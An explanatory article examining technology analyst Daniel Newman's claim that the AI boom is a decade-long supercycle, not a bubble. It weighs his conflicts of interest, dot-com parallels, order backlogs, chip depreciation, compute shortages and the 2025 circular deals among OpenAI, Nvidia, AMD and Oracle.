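# Daniel Newman's case that the AI boom is not a bubble

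## Who Daniel Newman is and what the bubble dispute is about

Daniel Newman is a technology analyst and the chief executive of the Futurum Group, a research and advisory firm in Austin, Texas. Since 2025 he has argued in television interviews, social media posts and podcast episodes that the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) is not a financial bubble. He calls it a "supercycle", meaning a rise in demand for AI computing that lasts a decade or more. The biggest corporate investors in AI spend about $700 billion a year on chips, data centers and power, according to the podcast host Derek Thompson in Metacast's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*. Newman and his critics disagree about whether this money is buying assets that will be profitable for many years or whether a good part of it will be lost.

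### Newman's work

Newman, a technology distribution executive, founded Futurum in 2016, according to It's Pronounced Data's *Futurum + ETR*. Futurum Group's biography of Newman lists seven best-selling books, columns for Forbes and MarketWatch, and regular appearances on CNBC and Bloomberg. The biography Newman supplied to the Milken Institute, a think tank that runs conferences for investors, emphasizes advice to institutional investors, corporate boards and chief executives of Fortune 100 companies. This is the work of an industry analyst, who follows products, orders and supply chains and sells the findings. Valuing shares is a different job, although Newman often comments on share prices too.

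Much of that commentary comes from The Six Five Pod, a weekly podcast that Newman hosts with Patrick Moorhead of the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy. One segment covers the week's technology news, and another, "Bulls & Bears", covers company results and share prices. In the October 12, 2026 episode, *Windows Goes Hybrid, Marvell's $90B Target, and the AI Routing Race*, Newman called Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, cheap relative to its profits and growth. Nvidia's market value was then close to $6 trillion, and Newman argued that it should reach $10 trillion within a couple of years if the company keeps executing. A third segment, "The Flip", is a mock debate in which the show assigns each host a side, so Newman's arguments there are poor evidence of his own views.

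The podcast has discussed the bubble question several times. Newman and Moorhead talked about "frothy" markets in July 2025, and in February 2026 The Six Five Pod (2026) took up the dispute over more than $650 billion of capital expenditure (capex). Capex is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. In the disclaimer to The Six Five Pod's *Grok 4, Galaxy Folds, AI Ethics, and Frothy Markets*, the hosts tell listeners that they are not investment advisors. Newman also comments on company earnings for broadcasters, as in NYSE's *Futurum Group CEO Daniel Newman Gives Takeaways from Nvidia's Q1 Earnings* (2026).

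### Who pays Futurum

Futurum sells research subscriptions, commissioned studies and advice, and most of its traditional customers are technology companies. Futurum Group (2025) described semiconductor research as one of its flagship products when it hired a new head for that practice. The firm also does marketing. Futurum Group (2023) announced the purchase of Visible Impact, which runs marketing for technology companies, to support clients from strategy through product launch to advertising campaign. Visible Impact writes some material that clients may publish under their own names. Clients that commission a performance test from Signal65, Futurum's testing business, may publish favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones.

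Those terms appear in Futurum Group's *Disclosures and Policies*, last updated in September 2026, which also lists many companies for which Futurum does or has done paid work. The list includes the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, as well as Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent out computing power. Together these companies sell most of the hardware and much of the cloud capacity whose future Newman is asked to judge. The list does not separate current clients from past ones or give any sums. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on it, but Futurum describes the list as incomplete, so their absence is only weak evidence that they have never been clients.

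Investors have also become customers of Futurum Group. In August 2025 the firm announced that a new unit, Futurum Equities, would publish stock picks for retail investors, starting with companies including Nvidia, AMD, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. In June 2026 it completed its purchase of Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), which surveys nearly 10,000 corporate technology buyers about their spending plans and sells the results to hedge funds, mutual funds and private equity firms. Futurum Group (2026) presented the deal as a way to reach far beyond technology vendors and serve financial markets directly.

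Futurum has rules meant to keep this business from influencing its opinions. The firm says that client relationships do not influence its coverage, that no single client provides more than 5% of revenue, and that it does not invest in companies it covers. Its analysts may not trade a company's shares for at least seven days after publishing on that company. The 5% limit keeps Futurum from depending on any one company, but the firm could still depend heavily on one industry, since twenty clients at 5% each could all be suppliers to the AI boom.

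Futurum Group now discloses less about shareholdings than it did in 2025. In the September 2025 version of its *Disclosures and Policies*, the firm declared that no employee held equity in any company cited in its research. The 2026 version omits that sentence but keeps the seven-day rule, which has a purpose only if analysts may own shares in the companies they write about. When Futurum announced its stock picks, it said that the firm "across its advisory and research practices" holds no positions in companies it covers, but this doesn't address individual employees' holdings. The current policy has no entry for Newman's own holdings, and the public disclosures don't show whether he owns AI shares or how many.

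Newman therefore has a commercial interest in the boom. When chip and cloud companies grow, they have more to spend on research, advice and marketing, and an analyst with access to them is in greater demand. The ETR purchase slightly offsets this interest, because hedge funds pay for accurate forecasts, including forecasts of a fall. Newman's interest in the boom is a good reason to check the figures against company accounts and against sources that earn nothing from the sector. It does not settle whether the argument is right, because orders, revenue and data center use do not depend on who reports them.

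### What people mean by a bubble

A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what later earnings can support, followed by a collapse. If a share triples in price and the company's profits then grow to match, there was no bubble, even if the buyers looked reckless at the time. A sharp fall alone does not show there was a bubble either, because shares in a sound company can drop by a third and recover. Since the definition depends on later earnings, nobody can confirm a bubble while prices are still rising, so people argue from indirect signs such as the ratio of share prices to forecast profits, the gap between spending and revenue, and the amount of borrowing.

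A critic who calls AI a bubble may mean that AI is useless, that AI shares are overpriced, or that companies are building too much capacity. In much of the public argument, people respond to a different claim from the one the critic made.

Hardly any prominent skeptics claim that AI is useless. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Wells Stringham (2026), who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, reports a November 2026 Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI (the share who see too much investment minus the share who see too little). In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure to say within six months that it was cutting back. Stringham argues that investors have begun to tell spending apart from results, not that they think AI is worthless. Thompson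 similarly argues that railroads and the internet were both bubbles and both changed ordinary life, with the golden age coming after the crash. Even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that investors were overexcited about AI, while also calling it the most important thing to happen in a very long time.

Whether AI shares are overpriced can change within a week, even if the technology stays the same. The market values a company that earns $10 billion a year at $600 billion if its shares trade at 60 times earnings, and at $300 billion if they trade at 30 times. If the multiple fell from 60 to 30, shareholders would lose half their money even if the company kept all its customers.

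The claim about capacity predicts a glut of data centers and chips, with more computing capacity than customers want to use at a price that covers its cost. The investor Mark Cuban gave a version of it in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble' and Warns AI Data Centres* (2026) reported that he warned of heavy borrowing and speculative trading, and said AI data centers may not need the vast resources now going into them. Cuban is worried partly because AI is progressing rapidly. On this view, the technology could succeed and the people who paid for the data centers could still lose money, because better systems would do the same work with less equipment.

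A glut would lower share prices. Idle capacity pushes down what its owners can charge, so their profits fall short of forecasts and shares that looked reasonably priced turn out to have been expensive. This link is easy to miss when commentators use different measures. After AI shares fell on November 5, 2026, the television host Jim Cramer called Nvidia a bargain at under 12 times the next year's earnings, while Skanda Amarnath warned on a Bloomberg podcast that AI capex tends to be either "on or off", according to *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026). Both could be correct, but Nvidia's earnings come from its customers' capex, so Cramer's multiple is low only if the spending that Amarnath worries about continues.

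### The dot-com crash

Nearly everyone in the dispute, including Newman, compares the present to the dot-com crash, the fall of internet and telecom shares that began in March 2000. In the late 1990s, investors bought into almost any company with a web address. The online marketplace company Commerce One reached a value of $21 billion with minimal revenue. TheGlobe.com, which had no income beyond its venture funding, rose 606% on its first day of trading. Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days and then went bankrupt. Smith (2025) gives these examples in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* and notes that investors often valued such firms by website traffic because they had no profits. At the market's peak, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, traded at about 60 times forecast earnings.

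Telecom companies were also building the networks that were supposed to carry the websites' traffic. They laid more than 80 million miles of fiber-optic cable across the United States. Many relied on a claim from the carrier WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the rate WorldCom claimed, but only eightfold at the actual rate. Networks built for the faster rate had far more capacity than they needed, and four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused.

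Borrowed money paid for much of the building. Credit and cash from new share listings funded the last stage of the boom, and rising credit costs ended it, according to RealClearMarkets' *Searching for the Bull's End?* (2025). The Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose from around 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% by May 2000. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel added to the debt by lending telecom carriers the money to buy their products, a practice known as vendor financing. This raised the suppliers' sales during the boom, but when carriers failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and future orders.

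The losses then spread well beyond the weak companies. Corning, the world's largest maker of optical fiber, had real products and customers, yet its shares fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002. Ciena, which makes equipment for fiber networks, saw its revenue drop from $1.6 billion to $300 million, and its shares lost 98% of their peak value. The Daily Upside's *Overenthusiastic or Just Right?* (2025) records that the Nasdaq lost nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. An index that falls that far must rise nearly fivefold to recover. The internet went on to do most of what its promoters had promised, but later than they had said. Critics in 1999 were right that the shares were too expensive and the networks too big, but wrong if they dismissed the internet itself as useless.

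### Newman's position

Newman holds that AI is in the early part of a supercycle. He has called it "multi-decade" and, in a January 2026 post quoted in Mishra's *Real AI Crisis Is Compute Shortage, Not Bubble, Says Daniel Newman* (2026), said it would last a decade or more. He sees too little computing power as the pressing problem. Schwab Network's *Data Center Buildout & NVDA Demand Show No Signs of A.I. Bubble* (2025) reports that he allowed in a December 2025 interview that some parts of the technology trade may be overheated. In his view, some companies have inflated valuations because they talk about AI constantly on earnings calls, while others overspend and brand themselves as AI businesses without earning real AI revenue. He places the core infrastructure companies, naming Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, outside any bubble because their revenue is real. Benzinga's *Futurum CEO Daniel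 Newman Calls Current AI Market Multi-Decade 'Supercycle'* (2025) reports that he accepts a bubble "really could exist" under one condition, a sudden glut in which customers use less of the capacity and the expected uses of AI fail to take off. He predicted that 2026 would be the "real year of proof", when the revenue produced by all this capital spending would become visible.

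## The comparison with the dot-com era

Newman has published few remarks on the dot-com era, most of them in two episodes of The Six Five Pod, in July and October 2025. Moorhead, who worked at the search company AltaVista during the boom, makes the longer comparisons in both.

On The Six Five Pod in July, Newman said Nvidia traded at 34 times forecast earnings, compared with roughly 18 to 22 times for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By contrast, he said, multiples in the "dot bomb days" were "completely out of whack". But he called it insane that some quantum computing companies were valued at $10 billion to $20 billion with no revenue, and he counted the trading app Robinhood and the data software company Palantir among the "frothy names". He also mentioned that he owned Robinhood shares, and that he and Moorhead both held stakes in Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips.

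In October, Newman said in The Six Five Pod's *Qualcomm, AMD, & Intel* that the internet bubble was "real", but that today's largest technology companies had such strong finances that he could not see them "falling in a bubble the way we saw back in the 2000 era". He was speaking in "The Flip", a debate in which a coin toss had given him the no-bubble side, but the argument fits what he has said elsewhere, so it is probably his real view. Moorhead, who had drawn the other side, kept to it after the debate ended: "We are in a bubble. And that's okay." He thinks bubbles pay for useful things and don't always burst.

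Neither remark deals with the fiber networks that telecom companies overbuilt in the 1990s, which are the closest parallel to today's data centers. That parallel matters more for Newman's general case against a bubble, which is based on full order books, real revenue and a shortage of computing power.

### Full order books

In October 2025 Newman pointed to Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company that builds servers for cloud providers. Its backlog of undelivered orders ran through 2027 and exceeded what its factories could make. On the podcast that month he made the same point about processors: "every chip that can be made right now will be sold".

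A backlog is weaker evidence of demand than use. A customer who places an order is forecasting its own needs, and if the forecast is wrong it can cancel, delay or renegotiate. Shortages make backlogs even less reliable, because buyers who fear a long wait order early or order the same thing from several suppliers. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, had full order books in 2000 but wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001. John Chambers, who ran Cisco then, considers the AI bubble harder to navigate than the dot-com one, according to *Cisco’s John Chambers lived through the dot-com crash* (Brady, 2026).

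Figures on how much capacity was in use would have given an earlier warning. City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble* cites the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures as saying that telecom companies were using less than 3% of their fiber capacity at the peak of the dot-com boom. Redpoint thinks AI is different because customers are using the capacity. The firm invests in technology companies, so it has much the same interest in the answer as Newman, but use is the right thing to measure.

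Oracle shows how far a backlog can exceed the business a company has done. *Forecasting the AI bubble*, an August 2026 analysis by theCUBE Research, another technology research firm, puts Oracle's contracted future revenue at $638 billion in 2026. Oracle expects only about 12% of that, or roughly $77 billion, to become revenue within twelve months. theCUBE Research notes that this does not make the contracts weak. But Oracle has to build and borrow now, and much of the revenue arrives three to five years later if the customers can still pay.

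### Real revenue and the Cisco comparison

Newman said in the December 2025 Schwab interview that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have real revenue. He was correct, and the evidence has since become stronger. Nvidia's data-center revenue reached $75.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, up 92% from a year earlier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grew 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, according to theCUBE Research. AWS's AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion, about 15% of AWS's total revenue.

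Revenue on this scale rules out a comparison with Pets.com, but not with Cisco, which was profitable in 2000 and sold equipment that the internet needed. Cisco's shares still lost more than 80% of their value and didn't regain their peak until December 2025. In his first Substack post, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that Nvidia is the Cisco of the AI boom (Rogelberg, 2025). Burry considers excess on the supply side the main sign of a bubble. On that view, Nvidia's sales show how much its customers are building but are little evidence of whether anyone needs that much.

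Moorhead had drawn the same parallel in July 2025, also comparing Robinhood's role to E-Trade's in the dot-com era. Share prices that year partly supported the comparison. The Wall Street Journal's *The Eerie Parallels Between AI Mania and the Dot-Com Bubble* put Robinhood's gain at 220%, close to E-Trade's 261% in 1999. But Nvidia had risen 54% by its October peak, far less than the leading shares of 1999.

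Valuation multiples also support Newman's case. Cisco traded at more than 100 times earnings in early 2000. Nvidia's multiple of forecast earnings was about a third of that when Newman made his comparison, and according to Cramer it was far lower in November 2026. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on bubble gauges kept by the technology writer Azeem Azhar, which showed industry multiples rising but well below their dot-com peaks.

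A low price-to-earnings multiple is reassuring only if the earnings last. According to a summary by AllMind, John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics has argued that the bubble in AI valuations already burst when multiples fell, and that the greater danger is an "earnings bubble", in which shares look cheap because a temporary boom has inflated profits.

The market for memory chips shows how this can happen. In the quarter that theCUBE Research examined, Micron shipped only a few percent more DRAM, the main working memory in computers, than in the quarter before, while the price per unit rose by more than 60%. Suppose shipments rose 3% and prices 62%. Revenue would grow by 67%, and nearly all of that growth would disappear if prices returned to their old level, even if customers kept buying the same amount. Micron's case doesn't show how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on scarcity.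 But the industry's statistics body forecasts $1.51 trillion in chip sales for 2026, more than half of it from memory, so a good part of the boom in semiconductor revenue could shrink without any fall in the use of AI.

### How long the chips last

Burry makes a separate argument about the profits of Nvidia's customers. A company that buys chips deducts their cost from its profits over the years it expects to use them, a practice known as depreciation. If a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of about $17 billion a year. If it expects them to last three years, it records about $33 billion a year, so its profit is about $17 billion lower in each of those three years.

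In November 2025 Burry accused the big cloud companies of depreciating their chips over too many years, given that Nvidia releases better ones every year or so. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long the chips stay useful. It cited the A100, a processor from 2020 that customers were still using heavily.

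Burry and Nvidia both had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares. Nvidia's evidence is sound but limited, because it comes from a period of shortage, when customers will rent an old chip because they cannot get a new one. If new chips were plentiful, the old ones would be the first to stand idle, since they use more electricity for the same work. theCUBE Research puts the useful life of this equipment at roughly three to six years, which covers both positions. Whether the figure is three years or six affects how soon a company must spend the money again and how much of today's reported profit is real, though not the cash it has already spent.

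### The shortage of computing power

Newman stressed the shortage most at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, in January 2026. "We don't have enough turbines," he said in an interview clip that Mishra quotes, referring to the machines that generate electricity for data centers. He expected the industry to face a critical lack of hardware over the next five to ten years because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves instead of only producing text, would need so much computing.

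Newman was right about the shortage. theCUBE Research lists bottlenecks in power, networking, fast memory and the packaging that joins memory to processors. A data center needs all of these, so the scarcest one limits how much capacity can open. When suppliers fix one bottleneck, another usually limits capacity instead.

Newman also seems to have been right that agents would raise demand. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said in May 2026 that the company had spent its entire AI budget for the year in four months, mainly on the coding agent Claude Code, according to an article published by Morningstar. Macdonald added that the spending had not produced a matching improvement, which counts against Newman's forecast about returns. Both points rest on the account of one executive at one company.

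The shortage is good evidence that there was no glut in 2026, but not that there won't be one in 2029. Manufacturers can deliver servers within months, while a new substation and transmission line can take a decade. A chip supplier can therefore report excellent sales for years before much of the equipment earns anything. Meanwhile, customers compete for existing capacity and pay high prices, and nobody learns how much they would buy at ordinary prices until supply catches up. theCUBE Research concludes that bottlenecks delay the discovery of whether the market has overbuilt.

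### The "real year of proof"

Newman has been answering doubts about returns since 2024, when the investment firm Sequoia Capital asked where the industry would find the $600 billion of revenue needed to justify its spending. Capex was then about $200 billion. In The Six Five's *Sequoia/A16Z/Goldman Rain On The AI Parade*, Newman called this a "timeline problem". He argued that chip and system makers had received the money first and that the revenue would follow when banks, manufacturers and hospitals used AI in their everyday software. He admitted that this would not comfort anyone trying to time a trade, and quoted an exchange from *The Big Short*, the film that made Burry famous, in which an investor insists that he is early but not wrong and is told that it's the same thing.

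By the winter of 2025 he was calling 2026 the "real year of proof". In a January post on X, which Mishra reproduces, he promised "significant AI ROI" (return on investment) that year. At CES he said enterprise AI would "show its face" in 2026. According to Benzinga, he conceded in the Schwab interview that the AI trade relied heavily on revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the real opportunity was in ordinary businesses. He never said how large a return would count as proof, which makes his forecast hard to disprove.

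AI companies' revenue did grow enormously. Anthropic, which sells its Claude models largely to businesses, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), a report on the company's securities filing. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, the latter mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. It also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

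Anthropic's sales show that businesses will pay for AI, but not that those businesses earn the money back, which is what Newman promised. If they did so on a large scale, the gain should eventually appear in productivity, the value that workers produce per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The national figures for the year Newman named do not show the gain, but new technology often takes years to affect such figures, so they do not prove that companies are wasting their money.

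Spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has begun to test Newman's argument about balance sheets. Moorhead put big technology companies' capex at $320 billion for 2025, and Thompson's figure for the biggest AI investors is now about $700 billion a year. In October 2025 Moorhead expected the companies to fund most of the next two years' building from their own cash flow, and to need debt and new shares after that. A month later, Azhar's gauges showed financing becoming riskier. Oracle is the weakest large case and isn't typical, but its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, was negative $24 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to theCUBE Research. A year after Newman gave strong balance sheets as the reason AI could not end like 2000, the notes to the November 2, 2026 episode of his own show, The Six Five Pod, describe cloud growth as exceeding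 free cash flow and name capital structure, "more than demand", as the constraint on who can expand.

With their strong balance sheets, Microsoft or Google could survive a bad investment in data centers far more easily than the indebted telecom carriers survived theirs. Hyperscalers like these can also cut their spending if demand weakens, as Moorhead said in October 2025. He thought the real risk was to companies that must commit cash two years ahead, such as chip factories. Newman's argument therefore works better for the buyers of AI equipment than for the suppliers, although the company he defends most often is Nvidia, a supplier.

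Newman accepts that a bubble "really could exist" if there is spare capacity. In 2026 there was no sign of widespread idle equipment, which supports his case. AWS was growing faster than it had in years, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which one would expect when capacity is hard to find.

### When scarcity could end

theCUBE Research thinks the test will come later. It accepts that demand is strong and that AI works, and still expects a bubble to burst if usable capacity grows faster than profitable use. It describes three outcomes. In a soft landing, customers absorb the new capacity as prices ease. In a delayed reckoning, which theCUBE Research considers most likely, bottlenecks keep the boom going through 2027 or longer while the gap between money committed and money earned widens. In a break, supply arrives before the cash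 does and lenders stop covering the difference. It puts the highest risk in 2028 and 2029, with 2029 the most likely year, and allows that power delays could push the date into the 2030s.

TheCUBE Research's dates come from a judgment about when factories and power lines will be ready, not from a model, and they could easily be wrong by years. In the same month, economists at the European Central Bank warned of a coming AI crash (Wilkins, 2026, *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming*). The indicators theCUBE Research proposes are more useful than its dates because anyone can check them as the results come in.

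| Indicator | If demand absorbs the supply | If a surplus is forming |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | Prices ease while shipments speed up | Prices fall and shipments stall |
| Chip packaging | Yields improve and new lines stay busy | Waiting times collapse as demand weakens |
| Chip rental | Prices ease while use stays high | Prices and use fall together |
| Data centers with power | Sites quickly start paid work | Sites have power but stand underused |
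| Backlog and cash | Orders turn into revenue and cash | Prepayments shrink and borrowing grows |

In August 2026, theCUBE Research saw signs of trouble only in the last row, where companies were relying more on debt and new shares, although investors were still willing to fund them.

This timing makes 2026 a weak test of Newman's case. He predicted strong sales and scarce computing power, but theCUBE Research also expects both in the years before a break. The two forecasts predict different results only once capacity becomes easy to get. Newman will have been right about demand if rental prices then fall and customers use much more computing. If use falls along with prices, that will be the glut he described to Schwab Network.

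## The 2025 circular deals among OpenAI, Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars with the companies that supply its computing power. Critics called the deals circular because some of the money could return to the company that paid it. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer or gives it shares, and the customer buys the supplier's products. Newman discussed the deals on his podcast within days and mostly approved of them.

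### Who pays whom

Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI opened data centers that could use a total of 10 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In return, OpenAI committed to filling the sites with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025).

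OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so the money can take a longer route back to Nvidia. Zitron (2026) traces this route in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*. Nvidia funds OpenAI, which rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company such as Microsoft or CoreWeave. The cloud company uses the rent to buy servers from Taiwanese manufacturers, which buy the chips inside them from Nvidia.

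AMD, Nvidia's main rival, gave OpenAI warrants instead of cash. These are rights to buy up to about 10% of AMD at a fixed share price. OpenAI earns the warrants as it buys six gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips, a purchase that Interesting Engineering++ values at $60 billion or more over five years. The fixed price is one cent a share, according to Briefly's *Experts Say This Is a Blinking Warning Sign of AI Bubble*, so the shares are practically free and the warrants work like a discount on the chips. The discount grows if AMD's share price rises.

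OpenAI also agreed to buy $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle. Oracle gives OpenAI no cash or shares, so this contract by itself is an ordinary purchase. Critics count it among the circular deals because Oracle has filled its data centers mostly with Nvidia chips. Money that Nvidia invests in OpenAI can go to Oracle for computing and then back to Nvidia for chips.

### How much of its own sales Nvidia would pay for

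The bank UBS estimated in October 2025 that Nvidia receives about $35 billion for each gigawatt of data center capacity, so ten gigawatts would bring it about $350 billion in sales. If Nvidia invested the full $100 billion and OpenAI spent all of it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would be paying for about 29% of those sales.

The share depends on the chip generation. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), finance chief Colette Kress put the revenue opportunity at $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, the generation on sale in 2025, and $40 billion for its successor, Vera Rubin.

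| Nvidia's sales per gigawatt | Sales from 10 gigawatts | $100 billion as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion (Blackwell) | $250 billion | 40% |
| $35 billion (UBS estimate) | $350 billion | 29% |
| $40 billion (Vera Rubin) | $400 billion | 25% |

On any of these figures, most of the money for the chips has to come from somewhere other than Nvidia, which rules out the crudest version of the charge, that Nvidia is simply buying its own products. But the example doesn't show who pays the rest. That amount is also larger than the table suggests, because a data center needs land, buildings, cooling and power as well as chips. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* puts the full cost of the 10 gigawatts at around $500 billion. After Nvidia's $100 billion, OpenAI and its partners would still need $400 billion from OpenAI's customers, new shareholders or lenders.

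The arithmetic also shows why Nvidia would want such a deal. For each gigawatt, it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI and sell $35 billion of chips. At its mid-2026 gross margin of about 75%, those chips would cost it about $9 billion to supply. Nvidia would be about $16 billion ahead before overheads and tax, even if its OpenAI shares later became worthless, provided somebody else paid the other $25 billion for the chips.

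### Vendor financing and sham sales

People often describe these deals as vendor financing, the kind of lending that Lucent and Nortel offered telecom carriers before 2000. A carrier that borrowed from Lucent owed a fixed sum whether or not its network made money. Nvidia instead planned to buy shares in OpenAI, which would never have to repay the money. Selling shares makes the customer less likely to go bankrupt than borrowing does, but it leaves the supplier worse off if the customer does go bankrupt, because lenders are paid before shareholders.

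*Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) counts $110 billion of Nvidia's commitments as vendor financing and compares them with Lucent's. That stretches the term, since most of the total was Nvidia's planned purchase of OpenAI shares. The comparison still holds in one respect, because each supplier funds some of its own sales, and those sales shrink when the funding stops.

In a sham sale, two companies pay each other for goods or services that neither needs, so that both can report revenue. OpenAI, by contrast, wants the chips and uses them to run products that people pay for. A circular deal can still mislead investors about how much customers would buy on their own, even if it is legal, fully disclosed and commercially sensible for both sides.

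### Inflated revenue and shared losses

Kahn (2025) reported that Nvidia's announcement had added to investors' unease about whether the revenue and earnings behind the AI boom were sound. Investing in a customer can raise a supplier's market value by much more than the amount invested. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends all of it on the supplier's products, and $6 billion of that ends up as net profit. If investors value the supplier at 20 times its annual profit, its market value rises by $120 billion. Those investors are assuming that the $6 billion will recur every year, but it will recur only if the supplier keeps funding the customer.

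The other worry is that losses would spread from one company to the next. OpenAI's $300 billion contract, if all of it is still outstanding, makes up nearly half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would be left with debts for data centers it had built for OpenAI and would probably buy fewer chips. Nvidia would lose those sales and part of the value of its investments, whereas a supplier with no stake in its customers would lose only the sales. AMD would lose one of its largest customers.

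These deals are a more serious problem if the suppliers have few other customers. Zitron, one of the harshest critics of the AI industry, argues that defenders of the boom overstate the number of customers, and cites analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic supply more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If that is roughly right, selling to several cloud companies protects Nvidia less than it appears to, because much of their demand comes from the same two customers.

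### What Newman said

Newman has made few public comments on the deals, and most come from two podcast episodes recorded before anyone knew which of the plans would go ahead.

In the September 29, 2025 episode of The Six Five Pod, *The Foundation of Future AI*, Newman summarized the critics' account of the Nvidia plan as "this big circular thing" but defended the plan. Start-up accelerators, he said, often invest in companies that will use their technology, and a company with Nvidia's cash can choose its investments. He stressed that Nvidia would pay in phases, as power and data centers became available, and that nothing legally required OpenAI to spend the money on computing, though he admitted it probably would. He called the plan "smart business" but said it was hard to blame the skeptics, since the same few companies were doing most of the winning and "we're still waiting for all that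 consumption to really take place".

He is more candid here than he usually is about the bubble, and his point about phases has held up well. A week later, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) wrote in *Dizzying deal delirium* as if OpenAI's stake in AMD and Nvidia's investment in OpenAI were both already under way. Neither was settled, because OpenAI had to earn the AMD shares through purchases and Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent.

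Newman's argument about legal conditions is weaker, because Nvidia did not need to restrict how OpenAI spent the cash if OpenAI had separately promised to fill the data centers with Nvidia chips. Moorhead noted in the same conversation that the milestones were themselves conditions.

The scale of Nvidia's investments weakens the comparison with accelerators. An accelerator puts small sums into many young companies and does not depend on them for its income. According to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of the industry's deals, Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. That was slightly more than Nvidia's revenue for the quarter.

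Newman was more enthusiastic about AMD's deal. On The Six Five Pod two weeks later, he called the warrants a "really clever deal" because they gave OpenAI a reason to make AMD's chips succeed. He told pessimists who thought AMD had given too much away that the deal "wasn't a giveaway" unless the sales failed to raise AMD's share price, which he said had already risen 40%. The investor Brad Gerstner took the opposite view and said AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had made a "bet the farm" move, according to Interesting Engineering++.

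By Newman's test, AMD's shareholders have done very well. The company's value passed $1 trillion in September 2026, and The Six Five Pod (2026) said its shares had risen roughly sixfold in a year. That gain far outweighs giving up a tenth of the company. But 10% of $1 trillion is $100 billion, which is more than the $60 billion low end of Interesting Engineering++'s estimate for the chips. If OpenAI earned every warrant and AMD kept that value, AMD could be handing over shares worth as much as the chips, or more. The share price is also a poor independent test of the deal, because it rose partly on investors' expectation that OpenAI would buy the chips. OpenAI can use valuable AMD shares to help pay for AMD chips, but if it stopped buying, the shares would probably fall just when it needed the money.

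In the same episode, Newman defended Oracle against a report in The Information that the company earned very thin margins on renting out Nvidia chips. He argued that a new data center, like a factory, has heavy costs before it brings in revenue, and that outsiders could not reliably work out the profit on one type of chip. He allowed that the report could be right, but doubted it mainly because he trusted Oracle's management: "I just don't think these companies are that dumb." Moorhead expected Oracle's margins on this business to be lower than its usual margins but higher than those of smaller AI cloud companies.

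Newman understood the deals as a way of funding purchases. He called Nvidia's planned $2 billion stake in Elon Musk's company xAI a good investment and also a "financing vehicle to help them buy all the chips". He also said that retail investors would be in a future OpenAI share listing "for exit liquidity", a trader's phrase for late buyers who let earlier investors sell.

The remaining sources add little. In The Six Five Pod's *Government Shutdown Blues*, from early October 2025, Newman mentioned Nvidia's $100 billion only in passing, but he said he does not personally invest in companies Futurum advises. That should rule out shares in Nvidia, AMD and Oracle if all three were clients at the time. Groq, in which he held a stake, announced a partnership with Nvidia later that year. In December, after reports that Amazon might invest $10 billion in OpenAI, the episode notes of The Six Five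 Pod (2025) listed a "circular deal" under the label "corporate venture logic". The label matches Newman's September argument, but the notes link to his posts without quoting them. The same episode also included a debate on whether OpenAI was a "tulip bubble", but this was part of The Flip, the show's mock debate.

### From investment to guarantee

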